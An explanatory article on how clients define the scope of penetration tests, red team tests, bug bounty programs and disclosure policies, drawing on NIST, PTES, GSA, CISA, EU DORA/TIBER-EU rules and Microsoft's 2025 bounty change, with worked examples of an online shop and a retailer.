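# Client-defined scope in penetration testing and bug bounty programs

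## What scope means in a security test

Many organizations check their computer security by letting outsiders attack it. A company hires specialists to break into its network, or offers to pay strangers for flaws they find on its website, and then fixes the flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that applies ideas from this practice to auditing AI companies, notes that hired attackers can expose critical flaws that well-qualified in-house teams missed. The client, meaning the organization being tested, almost always limits which systems the testers may touch, what methods they may use, and which discoveries it will pay for. These limits also determine how much anyone can learn from the test.

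### Four kinds of invitation

A penetration test is a contracted attempt, over a fixed period, to break into named systems and report the results. In the standard American description, from the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) by the US standards agency NIST, testers imitate real attackers, often with the same tools and against live systems and data. They mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. Most tests last only a few weeks, according to *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), the manual of the US General Services Administration.

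A red team test imitates a particular sort of attacker pursuing a goal, such as stealing the customer database, and the client's defenders usually do not know about it. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, a 2016 study by Knowles, Baron and McGarr based on interviews with 54 people in and around the British testing trade, describes it as a long penetration test, possibly with more methods allowed, such as deceptive emails or walking into the building. A red team test is a poor way to compile a list of flaws. NIST notes that covert tests in general show how much damage an intruder could do but leave many weaknesses unfound.

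Bug bounty programs and vulnerability disclosure policies address the public. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's programs, defines a bounty program as one in which a firm offers outsiders rewards for finding bugs in its systems. A disclosure policy tells outsiders how they may look for flaws and where to report them, usually with no reward. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for other federal agencies, includes an optional sentence in which the reporter accepts having "no expectation of payment".

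| | Who starts it | Who pays | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The client, by hiring a testing firm | The client, for the testers' work | The client and the testers, by agreement |
| Red team test | The client's senior managers | The client, for the testers' work | The managers and the testers, who also agree on a goal and a stopping point |
| Bug bounty program | The client opens the program; each researcher decides whether to take part | The client, for each qualifying flaw | The client |
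| Vulnerability disclosure policy | The client publishes the policy; each researcher decides whether to look | Usually nobody | The client |

A hired tester can argue for a wider test before signing. A bounty researcher reads finished terms and takes them or leaves them.

### A shop with three systems

A small online shop takes orders through its website. A separate payment provider collects customers' card details on its own servers. The shop also owns an old test server, where its developers once tried out a redesign. Nobody switched it off, and it still holds a copy of the customer list.

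The shop hires a firm for a week's penetration test. The scope is what the test covers, and here the two sides define it by writing down the website's addresses. Real scopes can be almost this simple. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the AI agents that attacked a university's network received twelve blocks of internet addresses, roughly 8,000 in all, and an order to test nothing outside them.

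The rules of engagement are an agreement on how the testers will conduct the test. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a manual by experienced penetration testers, distinguishes them from scope, which defines what will be tested. The shop might ask for attacks at night only, forbid flooding the website with traffic, give the testers a number to call, and tell them to stop if they come across customer records. In practice, one document often covers both the scope and the rules, and also authorizes the test. NIST treats the rules of engagement as the source of the testers' authority, because an organization's own policies usually prohibit the attacks used in a penetration test. At GSA, the system's security officer supplies the scope, and the officer, the system's owner, the head of the test and the testers all sign the rules.

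An exclusion is something the client places outside the scope. The shop excludes the payment provider and the test server. NIST recommends listing such systems by address, giving the example of a payroll database too important to risk in a particular kind of test. A client can also exclude a system by not listing it. Under the standard wording in CISA's template, any service missing from the list is "not authorized for testing", and the same words appear in the live *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of get.gov, a US government website. The US Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) also describes the opposite approach, where the policy covers every system except those it names. If nobody at the shop remembers the test server, it is out of scope under a list of permitted systems but in scope under a list of exclusions.

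Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it, and under computer misuse law it separates a test from a break-in. The owner of an online shop can authorize an attack on the shop's website but not on its payment provider, however much the shop depends on that provider.

### Three meanings of "out of scope"

When the shop tells its testers that the payment provider is out of scope, it means they must not attack the provider. Scope in this sense means permission, and it can apply to methods as well as systems. CISA's template does not authorize overwhelming a system with traffic, tricking staff or physical entry, whatever the target.

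In a bug bounty program, "out of scope" may mean only that the finder will not be paid. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* explains that clients of the company, which hosts bounty programs, choose two settings for each system, one for whether researchers may submit reports about it and one for whether the client will pay for them. (Refusing reports is not quite the same as forbidding attacks, though HackerOne describes scope as the assets a client wants people to hack.) GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, part of the code-hosting company's bounty rules, shows how easily the meaning can shift between forbidden and unpaid. GitHub does not allow attacks that flood its network and will not pay for them. Flaws that require local access to a machine are "out of scope and ineligible for bounty", but that entry does not ban looking for them.

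For someone reading the final report, "out of scope" also has a coverage sense, meaning that the report contains no test evidence about the excluded part of the system. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which applies to approved testing firms, requires every report to identify the systems that the client and testers agreed to put in or out of scope, and any other client restriction that affected the testing.

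Permission, payment and coverage often travel together, which is probably why one phrase came to serve for all of them. The shop shows how they separate:

- The shop opens a bounty program and lets researchers attack the test server, but pays only for flaws in the website. A researcher who finds the customer list has permission and gets no money.
- The penetration testers have permission to attack the whole website, but the week runs out before they reach the page for returning goods. Their report contains nothing about that page, although nobody excluded it.
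- The shop forbids its testers to attack the test server because the machine crashes easily. The testers compare its software version with published lists of known flaws and report what they find. NCSC requires a substitute of this kind when a customer keeps a critical component out of a test. The report now has some coverage of a system that the testers had no permission to attack.
- The payment provider runs its own bounty program. It permits attacks that the shop cannot permit, and pays for flaws that the shop will not pay for.

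Confusing the senses of "out of scope" does harm. A researcher who thinks testing the test server is forbidden, when it is only unpaid, leaves the server alone, and the customer list stays exposed. A researcher who makes the opposite mistake may commit a crime. And a customer who hears that the testers found nothing serious may wrongly assume that they checked the test server.

None of the three senses is a judgment about the flaw itself. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports and had language models sort them into accepted and rejected. In their main test, GPT-5, given just the report text, caught only about 28 percent of the rejected reports. Across the models, one of the two main sources of error was reports of plausible flaws in systems outside the client's list. In one such case, a researcher showed that a website revealed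 where its files were stored on the server. The flaw was real, but the reviewer closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that call for no security action, because the site was out of scope.

### The ordinary reasons for limits

Most limits have ordinary practical reasons, such as the risk of breaking a live system. NIST warns that any direct contact between a tester and a system can halt it unexpectedly, so a shop could pay for a test that takes its website down in December. Under PTES, testers ask the client's administrators which systems are fragile, meaning prone to crash, old or unpatched. But intruders also look for old and unpatched systems, so fragility is a better reason to test at night or attack an identical copy than to leave the system untested.

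Ownership is a harder limit. PTES notes that clients do not speak for their suppliers, and testers who don't check who owns a target may break into someone else's systems, such as a hospital's. The Department of Justice points out that cloud servers may hold strangers' data alongside the client's, and that the client may have no authority to let anyone in. But a supplier can give permission. GSA treats connections to other organizations as out of scope only until those organizations agree to a test, and CISA tells agencies to seek the vendor's authorization before excluding a system. Lack of ownership therefore fully explains an exclusion only if someone has asked the owner for permission.

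Personal data is another concern, because a tester who breaks into a customer list can see customers' information. The Department of Justice includes data sensitivity among the factors to consider when deciding what to put in scope. It also describes measures milder than exclusion, under which testers may view only as much data as they need to identify the flaw and may keep none of it. A client that can adopt such a rule has less need to exclude the whole system.

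Budget also limits scope. In a PTES example, a customer offers $100,000 for a test of one hundred addresses, or $1,000 each. That rate would be far too low for a single application on which the business depends, and underpaid testers have a motive to do an incomplete job. At a fixed price, every system the shop adds takes hours away from the website. NIST says tests so often have a narrow scope because resources, especially time, are limited. Those limits justify leaving some systems out, but they don't explain why the shop picked one system over another.

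The volume of reports is a problem particular to bounty programs. Zheng and colleagues describe reviewers who receive many duplicate reports of the same flaw and, more recently, a wave of convincing but baseless reports written with AI. If the shop's test server runs an old copy of the website's software, one mistake in the code may produce two reports and two claims for payment. HackerOne's *Scope Best Practices* advises clients to pay only for specific systems at first and to add others gradually. This is sensible advice about payment, but it gives the shop no reason to forbid testing of the server or to leave it out of a report.

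### The reason for suspicion

The client chooses which of its own systems the testers examine. Knowles and colleagues, reviewing earlier work by Geer and Harthorne, describe a conflict of motives in which clients want findings that are meaningful but that they can also advertise, while testers mainly want to discover flaws. A client that wants results it can advertise has a reason to steer the test toward its best-maintained systems.

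Limits on scope are not always so deliberate. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments*, an essay by a security practitioner, attributes some of them to office politics. Companies often test their web applications and network services separately because different teams maintain them, with separate budgets and different people held responsible for problems. The essay discusses a puzzle from another tester, Jake Williams. Suppose the client has excluded web applications, and the tester finds a flaw in the web programming language PHP that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It is unclear whether this is a web flaw, which would be out of scope, or a server flaw, which would be in scope. An intruder would not care about the distinction, and the essay concludes that many tests fail to imitate a typical attacker because clients set artificial limits. The essay reflects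 one practitioner's experience and gives no count of cases. Knowles and colleagues found no empirical review of how well penetration tests work in practice.

If the shop keeps the report to itself, the person most likely to be misled is the owner, who at least knows what the testers skipped. Once the shop shows the report to a bank or mentions it to customers, people who had no say in the scope rely on the result, and they may never see the list of exclusions. Leaving out the payment provider was reasonable if the provider had refused a test, but telling customers that testers had found the whole checkout secure would still mislead them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) documents that AI developers' bounty policies also exclude certain flaws and products, which raises the same problem. The questions for any such client are when its limit is reasonable and when the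 limit makes the result misleading.

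## Setting the scope of a penetration test

A client and its testers agree on the scope before any attack begins, using questionnaires, meetings and at least one signed document. PTES describes scoping as one of the most important and most neglected parts of a test. The decisions follow a rough order, starting with the purpose of the test, because later ones depend on earlier ones, though in practice they overlap. The scoping meeting often takes place after the client has signed the contract.

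### From the goal to the final report

Testers who follow PTES first ask why the client wants a test and whether an outside rule requires one. Often a rule does. Companies that process payment cards, for example, may need a test to meet the card industry's security standard. Under PTES, the primary goal is to find the weaknesses that would do the most damage to the business, and compliance is secondary. Testers therefore ask managers which data would create the greatest risk if someone exposed, corrupted or deleted it. For the online shop, that is probably the customer list, and starting there makes the shop more likely to remember the copy on its old test server.

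When a client with a very immature security program asks for a penetration test, PTES recommends starting instead with a vulnerability analysis, which looks for weaknesses without trying to break in through them.

Next the client lists its assets. This is easier for GSA because each of its systems should already have a security and privacy plan that describes the system's boundaries. The scope of a full test should match those boundaries. If no plan exists, the testers work out the scope with the security officers and the system's owner. The head of the test also validates the officers' choice of scope.

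Private clients often have nothing comparable. PTES describes clients who don't know what they need tested, and others who supply only the organization's name and expect the testers to find the rest. Some resist giving a list because a real attacker wouldn't get one. PTES acknowledges that withholding the list would be ideal for realism, but still requires explicit address ranges because testers who guess wrong may break the law. As a compromise, the shop could let its testers search public records for machines that seem to belong to it, and then confirm each one before they attack. The search might turn up the test server, which a list written from memory would miss.

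Then someone has to confirm who owns each item. PTES has the client verify that it owns its email server, its DNS server, the hardware its website runs on and its firewall, since companies often use outside suppliers for these. The testers then check the IP address ranges themselves. Ownership has to be confirmed for buildings too. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers in a county courthouse, although the state's court administration had hired them to test it. Location also matters, because laws differ between countries. PTES warns testers not to assume that their firm will take responsibility for any laws they break.

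Once the owners are known, the client and testers choose targets and methods. At GSA, the security officers and testers must balance comprehensive testing against attention to the riskiest features, and decide how much the testers will know. NIST's guide, as GSA summarizes it, distinguishes external tests, which start from the internet, from internal tests, in which the tester plays an insider or an intruder already past the outer defenses. GSA's standard test is "gray box", meaning the testers receive some inside knowledge, including a network diagram, earlier scan results and an account for each type of user. Most testers have a few weeks, whereas a real attacker may spend months or years learning about a system. GSA allows a test with no inside knowledge only if its chief information security officer approves.

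The testers' starting point affects coverage as much as the choice of systems does. If an online shop includes its website in the scope but gives the testers no customer account, they may never see the pages behind the login.

The scope should cover testing methods in the same detail. PTES includes questions about whether testers may try to guess passwords and what they should do after breaking into a machine: look for weaknesses on it, try to gain full control of it, or stop. If testers will send deceptive emails, the client approves the cover stories in writing, because some lures that work well for criminals are unacceptable in an office. PTES calls for tests that might overwhelm a service to be run on an identical copy that is not in live use.

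Before signing the rules of engagement, the owner of a GSA system must notify every third party that the test will affect, including cloud and internet providers and the owners of other systems on the same platform. Notice is enough for those whose systems may only be affected indirectly, but a supplier whose own systems are targets must agree to the test. PTES also calls for a security contact at the cloud provider, in case the testers find a flaw that endangers the provider's other customers. Under PTES, the one exception to giving notice is for a company that monitors the client's network for attacks. Nobody should warn that company about a test meant to measure how fast it responds, but testing its own equipment does require notice.

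Under PTES, testers of a website on a hosting company's machines must tell the client beforehand that they will look for flaws only in the website. They will miss flaws in the infrastructure underneath, which an attacker could still use to get in. The warning gives the client time to ask the hosting company for more access.

The client and testers can then write the rules of engagement. If they follow PTES, the rules would cover working hours, emergency contacts, short daily meetings and whether the defenders may block the testers' traffic. They would also cover how testers can prove that they reached sensitive data without taking it, for example with a screenshot of a database's structure. GSA forbids its testers from keeping access after the test window closes, introducing new vulnerabilities or altering a system's logs. If they discover a reportable security incident, they must stop at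 once.

Under one GSA rule, when testers report a high-risk flaw, the system's owner agrees not to modify the system until the test ends or the testers approve a change. This keeps the target stable for the testers, but may leave a known flaw open on a live system for days. A company with a flaw that exposes customer data should insist on fixing it immediately, even if the rest of the test suffers.

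Testers have permission to carry out the plan only once it is signed. Under PTES, testing starts only after the client signs a document that states the scope and acknowledges that testing can crash systems. At GSA, the central security office must approve the rules, and its approval authorizes specific members of the test team.

Suppose that on Wednesday, with the test under way, the shop's manager remembers the old server and phones the testers to ask them to look at it. Under PTES, they would wait until both sides had signed a statement of work, and the extra hours would be charged at a rate already in the contract. This is partly because unpaid additions can ruin a testing firm, and partly because the testers need proof, for legal reasons, that they had permission. After a phone call, it may be hard to establish who asked for what. The testers also need to check who owns the server, just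 as they did for the original targets.

PTES adds 20 percent to the estimated time to allow for events such as a network failure or a round of meetings after a serious finding. If nothing goes wrong, the client gets that time back as additional work. The shop could use it for the test server without increasing the budget.

The final report should record what the testers left out, as NCSC requires of the firms it approves. For a full test of a web application, GSA requires testers to work through every check in a public testing guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that specializes in software security, and to note which checks did not apply. Findings must stay in the report even after the owner fixes them, and so must false alarms. But GSA's list of required report contents does not mention systems left out of scope, so a reader may also need the rules of engagement to learn which systems were excluded.

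A good entry for an exclusion takes two or three lines. For the shop's server, it might read: "The client excluded this old test server because it crashes easily. We compared its software version with published flaws and did not attack it." For the payment provider, the entry should record whether the shop asked for consent and what the provider answered.

### What the price does to the scope

Price limits all of these choices, and a simple price per address can distort them. In the PTES example, a customer offers $100,000 for one hundred addresses, but the resulting rate of $1,000 per address works only at that volume.

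For example, suppose a test of 100 addresses costs $100,000, including $20,000 for planning, ownership checks and the report. Ninety of the addresses lead to simple machines that cost $300 each to test, or $27,000 in all. The other ten lead to complicated applications that cost $5,300 each, or $53,000 in all.

To save money, the customer could remove fifty simple machines, which would halve the number of addresses but take only $15,000 off the price. If the customer removed everything except one application, testing it would cost $5,300, and some planning and reporting would remain. If those shrank to $8,000, the bill would be $13,300, compared with $1,000 at the average rate.

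These prices create a bad incentive. The quickest way to cut the total is to drop the ten applications, which saves $53,000 and leaves 90 percent of the addresses in scope. The customer could then report that testers had covered nine-tenths of its network, even though it had removed the systems that needed the most work and perhaps carried the most risk. The percentage of addresses tested is therefore a poor measure of coverage. A customer that needs a cheaper test would do better to get a separate price for each application and then decide which ones can wait until next year.

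### One budget, two tests

Under PTES, testers should know the difference between examining one application intensively and searching a wide range of addresses for any way in. A client can also define a test by a goal and let the testers choose how to reach it, which uses the budget very differently.

Suppose the shop grows into a retailer with 60 addresses on the public internet. It now keeps its own payment records, showing who paid and who received refunds, on an accounting server that outsiders can't reach directly. It has $36,000 for a test, enough for 24 days at the testing firm's rate of $1,500 a day. The firm plans 20 days of work and holds four in reserve, in line with the PTES allowance. Preparation and reporting take five of the 20 days, which leaves 15 days, or 120 hours, for the attack.

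| | Test the 60 public addresses | "Reach the payment records" |
|---|---|---|
| How the testers spend 120 hours | 20 scanning all the addresses, 50 on fifty simple machines, 50 on ten applications | 20 studying the company, 40 getting in, 45 moving through the internal network, 15 trying a second route |
| What they examine | All 60 public addresses and nothing inside | 6 public addresses and 8 internal machines |
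| What the retailer learns | Which flaws the testers found at each address | Whether the testers reached the records, and by what steps |
| What remains unknown | Whether an intruder could get from any of those flaws to the records | The condition of the other 54 addresses |

Testers working through a list of the retailer's systems might find a serious flaw in the page for returning goods, along with two dozen minor ones, and the retailer would get a list of repairs. Testers whose goal is to reach the payment records might never open the returns page. They might trick an employee into revealing a password, log in to the staff website and move from there to an internal file server. There they could find a script containing the accounting administrator's password and use it to open the payment records. Each weakness might look modest by itself. The list would have included the staff website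 but not the file server, which has no public address.

A goal-based test and a checklist test cannot replace each other. PTES says that every penetration test should have a goal, but GSA's full tests use no scenarios and require testers to run every applicable check. That probably suits an agency that has to test many systems to the same standard, year after year. A retailer that has never had a test might start with the checklist, because it needs to fix the obvious flaws anyway and a goal-based test would be an expensive way to find one of them. After that, it would learn more from a goal-based test.

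A failed attempt at the goal is harder to interpret than a clean result from the list. If the testers don't reach the records, the retailer has learned only that a few skilled people found no route in 120 hours. An attacker with six months might still find one.

An exclusion also matters more when the test has a goal. If the retailer removes one address from a list of 60, the report loses one entry. If it puts the file server off limits in the test with a goal, the testers lose their only route to the payment records, and reporting that they did not reach those records would be true but badly misleading. A client that sets a goal should be very reluctant to forbid the paths toward it, and the report should list the paths the testers could not try.

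In either test, the retailer alone decides whether the file server is off limits. At GSA, the head of the test and the central security office have some say, but both belong to the same agency as the system's owner. For the EU's most important financial firms, the law involves someone from outside the firm in the decision.

### An authority checks the client's choice

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that took effect in January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. These are red team tests based on intelligence about the attackers most likely to target the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover the largest banks, central counterparties, major trading venues and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion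 in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small control team within the firm knows about the test.

The EU modeled its rules on a method for such tests that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2018. The current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains how to carry out each step. TIBER stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. Firms can also use the framework voluntarily. Where the framework and the law differ, the law prevails. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks it supervises, notes that only DORA and its regulation are legally binding.

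The process starts when the authority notifies the firm. Within three months of the notice, the firm submits a project plan and names the person who will lead its control team. Within six months of the notice, it must submit a scope specification document approved by its management body, in effect the board. The authority then approves the document if it is complete and would allow an "appropriate and effective" test. The regulation sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so agreeing on the scope may take longer than six months.

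The document starts with functions, meaning services that the firm performs, and works down to machines. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its ability to keep operating or its compliance with financial law. The firm lists every such function it has identified. For each one that it leaves out of the test, it explains why. For each one that it includes, it gives its reasons and names:

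- the computer systems that support the function
- any outside supplier that runs one of those systems
- the countries in which the firm uses each system
- a first description of what the testers will try to achieve there.

Working in this order partly solves the forgotten-server problem. The control team asks what the payment service needs to run and adds each system named to the list, whereas an ordinary scoping meeting relies on somebody remembering that a machine exists. A machine that no service depends on, such as the shop's abandoned test server, can still be missed.

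The European Commission also tells firms what to consider when they choose which functions to test. The criteria include the function's possible effect on financial stability, its importance to daily business, how easily it could be replaced, how many other firms depend on it and any intelligence about threats to it. Cost and fragility are not among the criteria. Firms assess the risk of crashing a live system separately and consult the authority on that assessment before the attack begins. A firm with a fragile payment system is expected to take precautions during the test, and it must justify in writing any choice to leave the system out.

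### Flags and the routes to them

A flag is an objective that the testers must achieve to show that they have compromised a system. The control team sets at least one flag for every system in scope. Each flag concerns confidentiality (reading secret data), integrity (changing data) or availability (interrupting the service). The regulation adds authenticity as a fourth category.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) uses interbank payments as an example. One part of that function, providing payment services to major financial institutions, depends on SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. For the first flag, which concerns availability, testers must show that an attacker could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT infrastructure and delay transactions. For the second, which concerns integrity, they must show that they could steal money by changing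 the accounts that receive it.

Flags resemble the retailer's goal of reaching the payment records, and they also leave open which routes testers may take. The ECB lets testers use any part of the firm's IT infrastructure as an entry point, where they first get in, or as a pivot point, a machine they control and use to reach the next one. The ECB says this makes the test realistic. Many more attackers could start with an employee's laptop or a neglected web server than with a bank's payment system. If testers could touch only the systems that support critical functions, they would have to start in places that a real intruder reaches last.

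Under this rule, the retailer could not have protected its file server just by leaving it off the list of important systems. Leaving a function out of scope means that the testers have no objective there. The server would have no flag, but the testers could still pass through it to reach another system.

Contracts must forbid testers from testing out-of-scope systems without authorization, and the test plan lists the techniques they may not use. A firm might try to use these restrictions to keep testers away from a server it would rather not have tested. But the authority also approves the test plan, so a reviewer outside the firm can object.

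Suppliers also limit the scope, because a firm cannot authorize tests on infrastructure that belongs to someone else. The ECB recommends that firms include a right to test in their contracts with IT suppliers. This is good advice for ordinary clients too. The online shop would have had more influence over its payment provider before signing the contract than when asking for permission to test years later.

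A function can be in scope and still not be tested. After the authority approves the scope, an outside intelligence firm proposes attack scenarios, which together must target every function in scope. The head of the control team then chooses at least three of them. If a firm has nine functions in scope and only three scenarios are chosen, some functions may well not be attacked. The ECB acknowledges this and presents the scope as a set of options from which the scenarios come.

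Testers may also run out of time. If the authority agrees, the control team can then give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network or information about a target. Without leg-ups, testers could spend all 12 weeks on a strong outer defense and never examine what is behind it. The testers record each leg-up in their report so that readers can tell which results were achieved without help.

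After the test plan is approved, the head of the control team and the authority's test managers must both agree to any change to the scope, the target systems or the flags. This is like the PTES rule about written changes, except that a public official must also agree.

Two documents record the limits of the test after it ends. The European Commission requires a summary report to the authority, explaining why functions and systems were included or excluded. The authority then issues an attestation, a certificate that the test met the requirements. It names the functions in scope and any of them that the testers did not test. It does not have to name the functions that the firm left out of scope, so someone who saw only the attestation could not tell what they were. Other authorities asked to recognize the test should also receive the summary report.

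### What the authority's check costs and misses

The ECB publishes no price for a test, but its timetable gives some idea of the cost. A test lasts about 62 weeks, excluding the authority's review of the test reports, if a firm takes the full six months to prepare and the full 18 weeks for the closing reports and exercises, but the shortest time the framework indicates for the intelligence work and the attack. The regulation requires an external red team to have a manager and at least two other testers. If all three worked full time for the minimum 12 weeks, they would put in 180 days. At the retailer's rate of $1,500 a day, the attack alone would cost $270,000, more than seven times the retailer's whole budget, though the real rate for such specialists could be quite different. The ECB cites resources and costs as the reason for leaving three years between tests, and a bank can rebuild a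 good part of its network in that time.

Size also forces omissions. The ECB accepts that a large firm may be unable to test all its critical functions at once, and suggests a maximum of ten as a rule of thumb. A table at the back of the framework says that the scope includes all of them, but the regulation resolves the conflict by allowing omissions that the firm explains. The limit of ten is flexible because firms may combine functions into broader ones. A bank could list card payments, transfers and direct debits as three functions, or list "payments" as one. The broader label leaves room for other functions, but it also makes it easier to leave part of a function untested without explaining why.

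The firm's continuing role in drafting is a more serious weakness. An authority can question an omission when the firm has listed the function as critical and given a poor reason for leaving it out. But if the firm never identified the function as critical, the authority has to know enough about the business to notice that it is missing.

Some countries and supervisors have ways to help with this. The *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), a template from the Dutch central bank (DNB), suggests that firms draw their functions from DNB's list of potential critical functions for their sector, which gives the reviewer something to compare with the firm's own list. For the largest banks, the ECB has its test managers consult the bank's supervisory team, which should know the business well, before they approve the scope. The regulation, however, encourages authorities to keep test managers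 from supervising the firm they are testing. A bank may speak more openly about its weak points to someone who isn't also its supervisor, but that person will usually know less about the bank.

The standard forms could make omissions easier to see. The ECB requires an explanation for every function left out, but the tables in its optional template have a column for the reasons to include a function and none for the reasons to omit one. DNB's tables have the same gap. A control team could fill in every box without explaining its omissions, and the reviewer would have to notice. DNB's template also asks for approval from one senior executive, whereas the regulation requires the management body to approve the scope of a mandatory test. The management body's approval matters because, once it has read the omissions, it cannot easily blame them on the technical staff later.

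The public cannot easily judge whether outside review produces better scopes. The ECB refers to experience from numerous tests, but its framework and scope guidance contain no figures on how often authorities reject an omission or what testers found after a firm widened its scope. Participants use code names for the tested firms and restrict access to the reports, and authorities share lessons in anonymous form. This secrecy is sensible because a report on how to break into a bank would be valuable to criminals. The ECB describes the tests as snapshots and warns against reading them as comprehensive assessments.

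The main argument for the model is therefore its design. A small client can't afford much of that design, but it can afford the written explanations. The retailer could list its five or six most important services, write a sentence explaining each one it leaves out of the test, and have its owner sign the page before the testers start.

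## Setting the scope of a bug bounty or disclosure program

The published terms of a bounty program or disclosure policy have to replace the scoping meeting held for a penetration test. They tell researchers which systems they may test, which flaws the client wants to hear about and which ones earn money. A penetration test ends after a few weeks, and testers can phone the client if they are unsure about a target, but a program or policy may stay open for years, and the client has never met most of the people who read it. In 2026 some large clients, overwhelmed by reports written by AI, also tightened the limits on who may report and how often.

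### Where to draw the boundary

The most cautious boundary is a closed list of named systems, but such a list can become intricate. For the fictional domain agency-service.gov, the sample scope in CISA's template covers four named addresses and excludes every other address under the domain. It also excludes a whole branch of customer applications, except for a smaller branch inside it. A researcher who finds a machine has to work through these exceptions before testing it. Another entry in the sample, *.agency-brand.gov, is much simpler. The asterisk is a wildcard, so the entry covers every address ending in that name, including any the agency creates later.

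A client can instead include everything it owns in the scope, apart from named exceptions. For the online shop, this would bring in the forgotten test server. But researchers, rather than the client, must then check who owns a system, such as whether a machine at a hosting company belongs to the shop or to another of the host's customers. The shop can help by publishing the domains it knows about and inviting questions about the rest, as CISA's template does.

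The broadest rule, in scope by default, covers everything relevant unless the client has excluded it. In its widest form, a flaw counts if it affects the client's service, whoever wrote the code. If the shop's website runs on open-source shopping software, a flaw in that software would qualify. Researchers could look for it in a copy on their own computers.

Some boundaries depend on how much harm a flaw could do. Wordfence, a security company, pays for flaws in plugins and themes, which are add-ons for WordPress websites, mostly written by other developers. Under its terms as of April 2025, a flaw that let a stranger run code on a website qualified if the plugin had at least 25 active installations. SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to the site's database, required at least 500. For most other flaws, the minimum depended on the researcher's record: 50,000 installations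 for a newcomer, 10,000 for the middle tier and 500 for the top tier.

If a plugin with 20,000 installations lets any visitor change a site's settings in some moderately harmful way, a newcomer who reports it earns nothing, while a middle-tier researcher gets paid for the same discovery. Counting installations is a sensible way to estimate harm, but the flaw is equally dangerous whoever finds it, so the researcher tiers make more sense as a way to ration reviewers' time.

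### Exclusions by kind of flaw

Clients also exclude certain attacks and flaws wherever they occur. Some of these exclusions protect the system from the test. CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The guide suggests prohibiting denial of service (making a system unavailable, for example by flooding it with traffic), social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), planting malware, and copying or changing data, among other activities.

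A program can ban a testing method and still accept reports of the flaws that method would exploit. Suppose one odd search on the shop's website keeps the server busy for thirty seconds. A researcher who sends that search once has shown, without causing an outage, how an attacker could take the shop offline. If the policy only lists "denial of service" as excluded, the researcher can't tell whether to report the flaw. The shop should forbid flooding but say that it still wants reports of weaknesses that would make flooding easy. Wordfence comes close to this by excluding denial-of-service flaws only when they lack a considerable and demonstrable impact.

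Other exclusions cover flaws that the program considers minor. Wordfence doesn't pay for flaws that only a site's administrator could exploit. GitHub closes reports about missing security headers (instructions a website sends to the browser) unless the researcher shows how an attacker could exploit the gap. Listing these exclusions saves reviewers from explaining the same decision repeatedly.

The reasoning is weaker when an exclusion depends on the access an attacker would need. A client might exclude attacks that require a position on the victim's network, such as control of a café's wi-fi, because few attackers have one. That may be fair for a machine that never leaves a locked office, but it is a poor assumption for laptop software that downloads updates wherever its owner is. Researchers have publicly disputed exclusions based on the attacker's access with AMD and Valve.

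GitHub also excludes attacks that it considers the user's responsibility. If a victim has to seek out an attacker's content, for example by copying a malicious code repository, GitHub generally places the security boundary at the victim's decision to trust that content. It applies the same reasoning to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks an AI tool, if the user chose to give the tool that text. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass a real security control without relying on the user to trust the attacker's content.

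The argument is strong for repositories, because the underlying software runs some of their code as part of its normal operation. It is weaker for AI tools, since people often ask them to look at an unfamiliar file because they don't yet know whether to trust it. A client that excludes this kind of flaw from its bounty program still needs someone to look for it.

### Accepting more than the client pays for

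A client can accept reports about more than it pays for. CISA's template includes optional wording for agencies that run bounty programs, telling researchers that only reports about some systems may earn money. Wordfence pays no bounty for an excluded flaw but may give it a CVE ID, a number in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. It reviews such reports as time allows, but typically gives reports in scope a first review within five to seven business days. GitHub rewards some low-risk reports with branded merchandise if they lead to a fix.

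For a client with little money, this is usually better than a narrow policy, but people who make a living from bounties will probably concentrate on systems where flaws earn a reward. If the shop paid only for flaws in its website, few researchers would look at the test server, so a lack of reports wouldn't show that the server is secure.

### Microsoft's change of December 2025

Before December 2025, Microsoft's bounty program defined a separate scope for each eligible product or service. That month, Tom Gallagher, a vice president of Microsoft's security response center, announced at the Black Hat Europe conference that all of the company's online services are now in scope by default, including new services as soon as Microsoft releases them. The change, described in Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, also covers web domains and corporate infrastructure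 that the company owns and manages.

The larger departure is that flaws in other companies' commercial software and in open-source components can now earn an award if they affect Microsoft's online services. Gallagher argued that attackers don't care who owns the code and that flaws often appear where components meet. Microsoft also promised to do whatever it takes to fix such a flaw, regardless of who maintains the code.

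The flaw must be critical and have a "direct and demonstrable impact" on Microsoft's online services. Imagine that Microsoft launched a photo service last week and that the service uses an open-source program to resize pictures. A researcher finds a flaw in the resizing program. Several outcomes are possible:

- An attacker can take over the photo service's servers by uploading a picture. The flaw qualifies, although Microsoft didn't write the program and nobody had added the service to a list.
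- The flaw reveals only which version of the program is running. It isn't critical, so the new rule doesn't promise an award.
- The faulty code is present on the servers, but no uploaded picture ever reaches it. There is no direct impact on the service.
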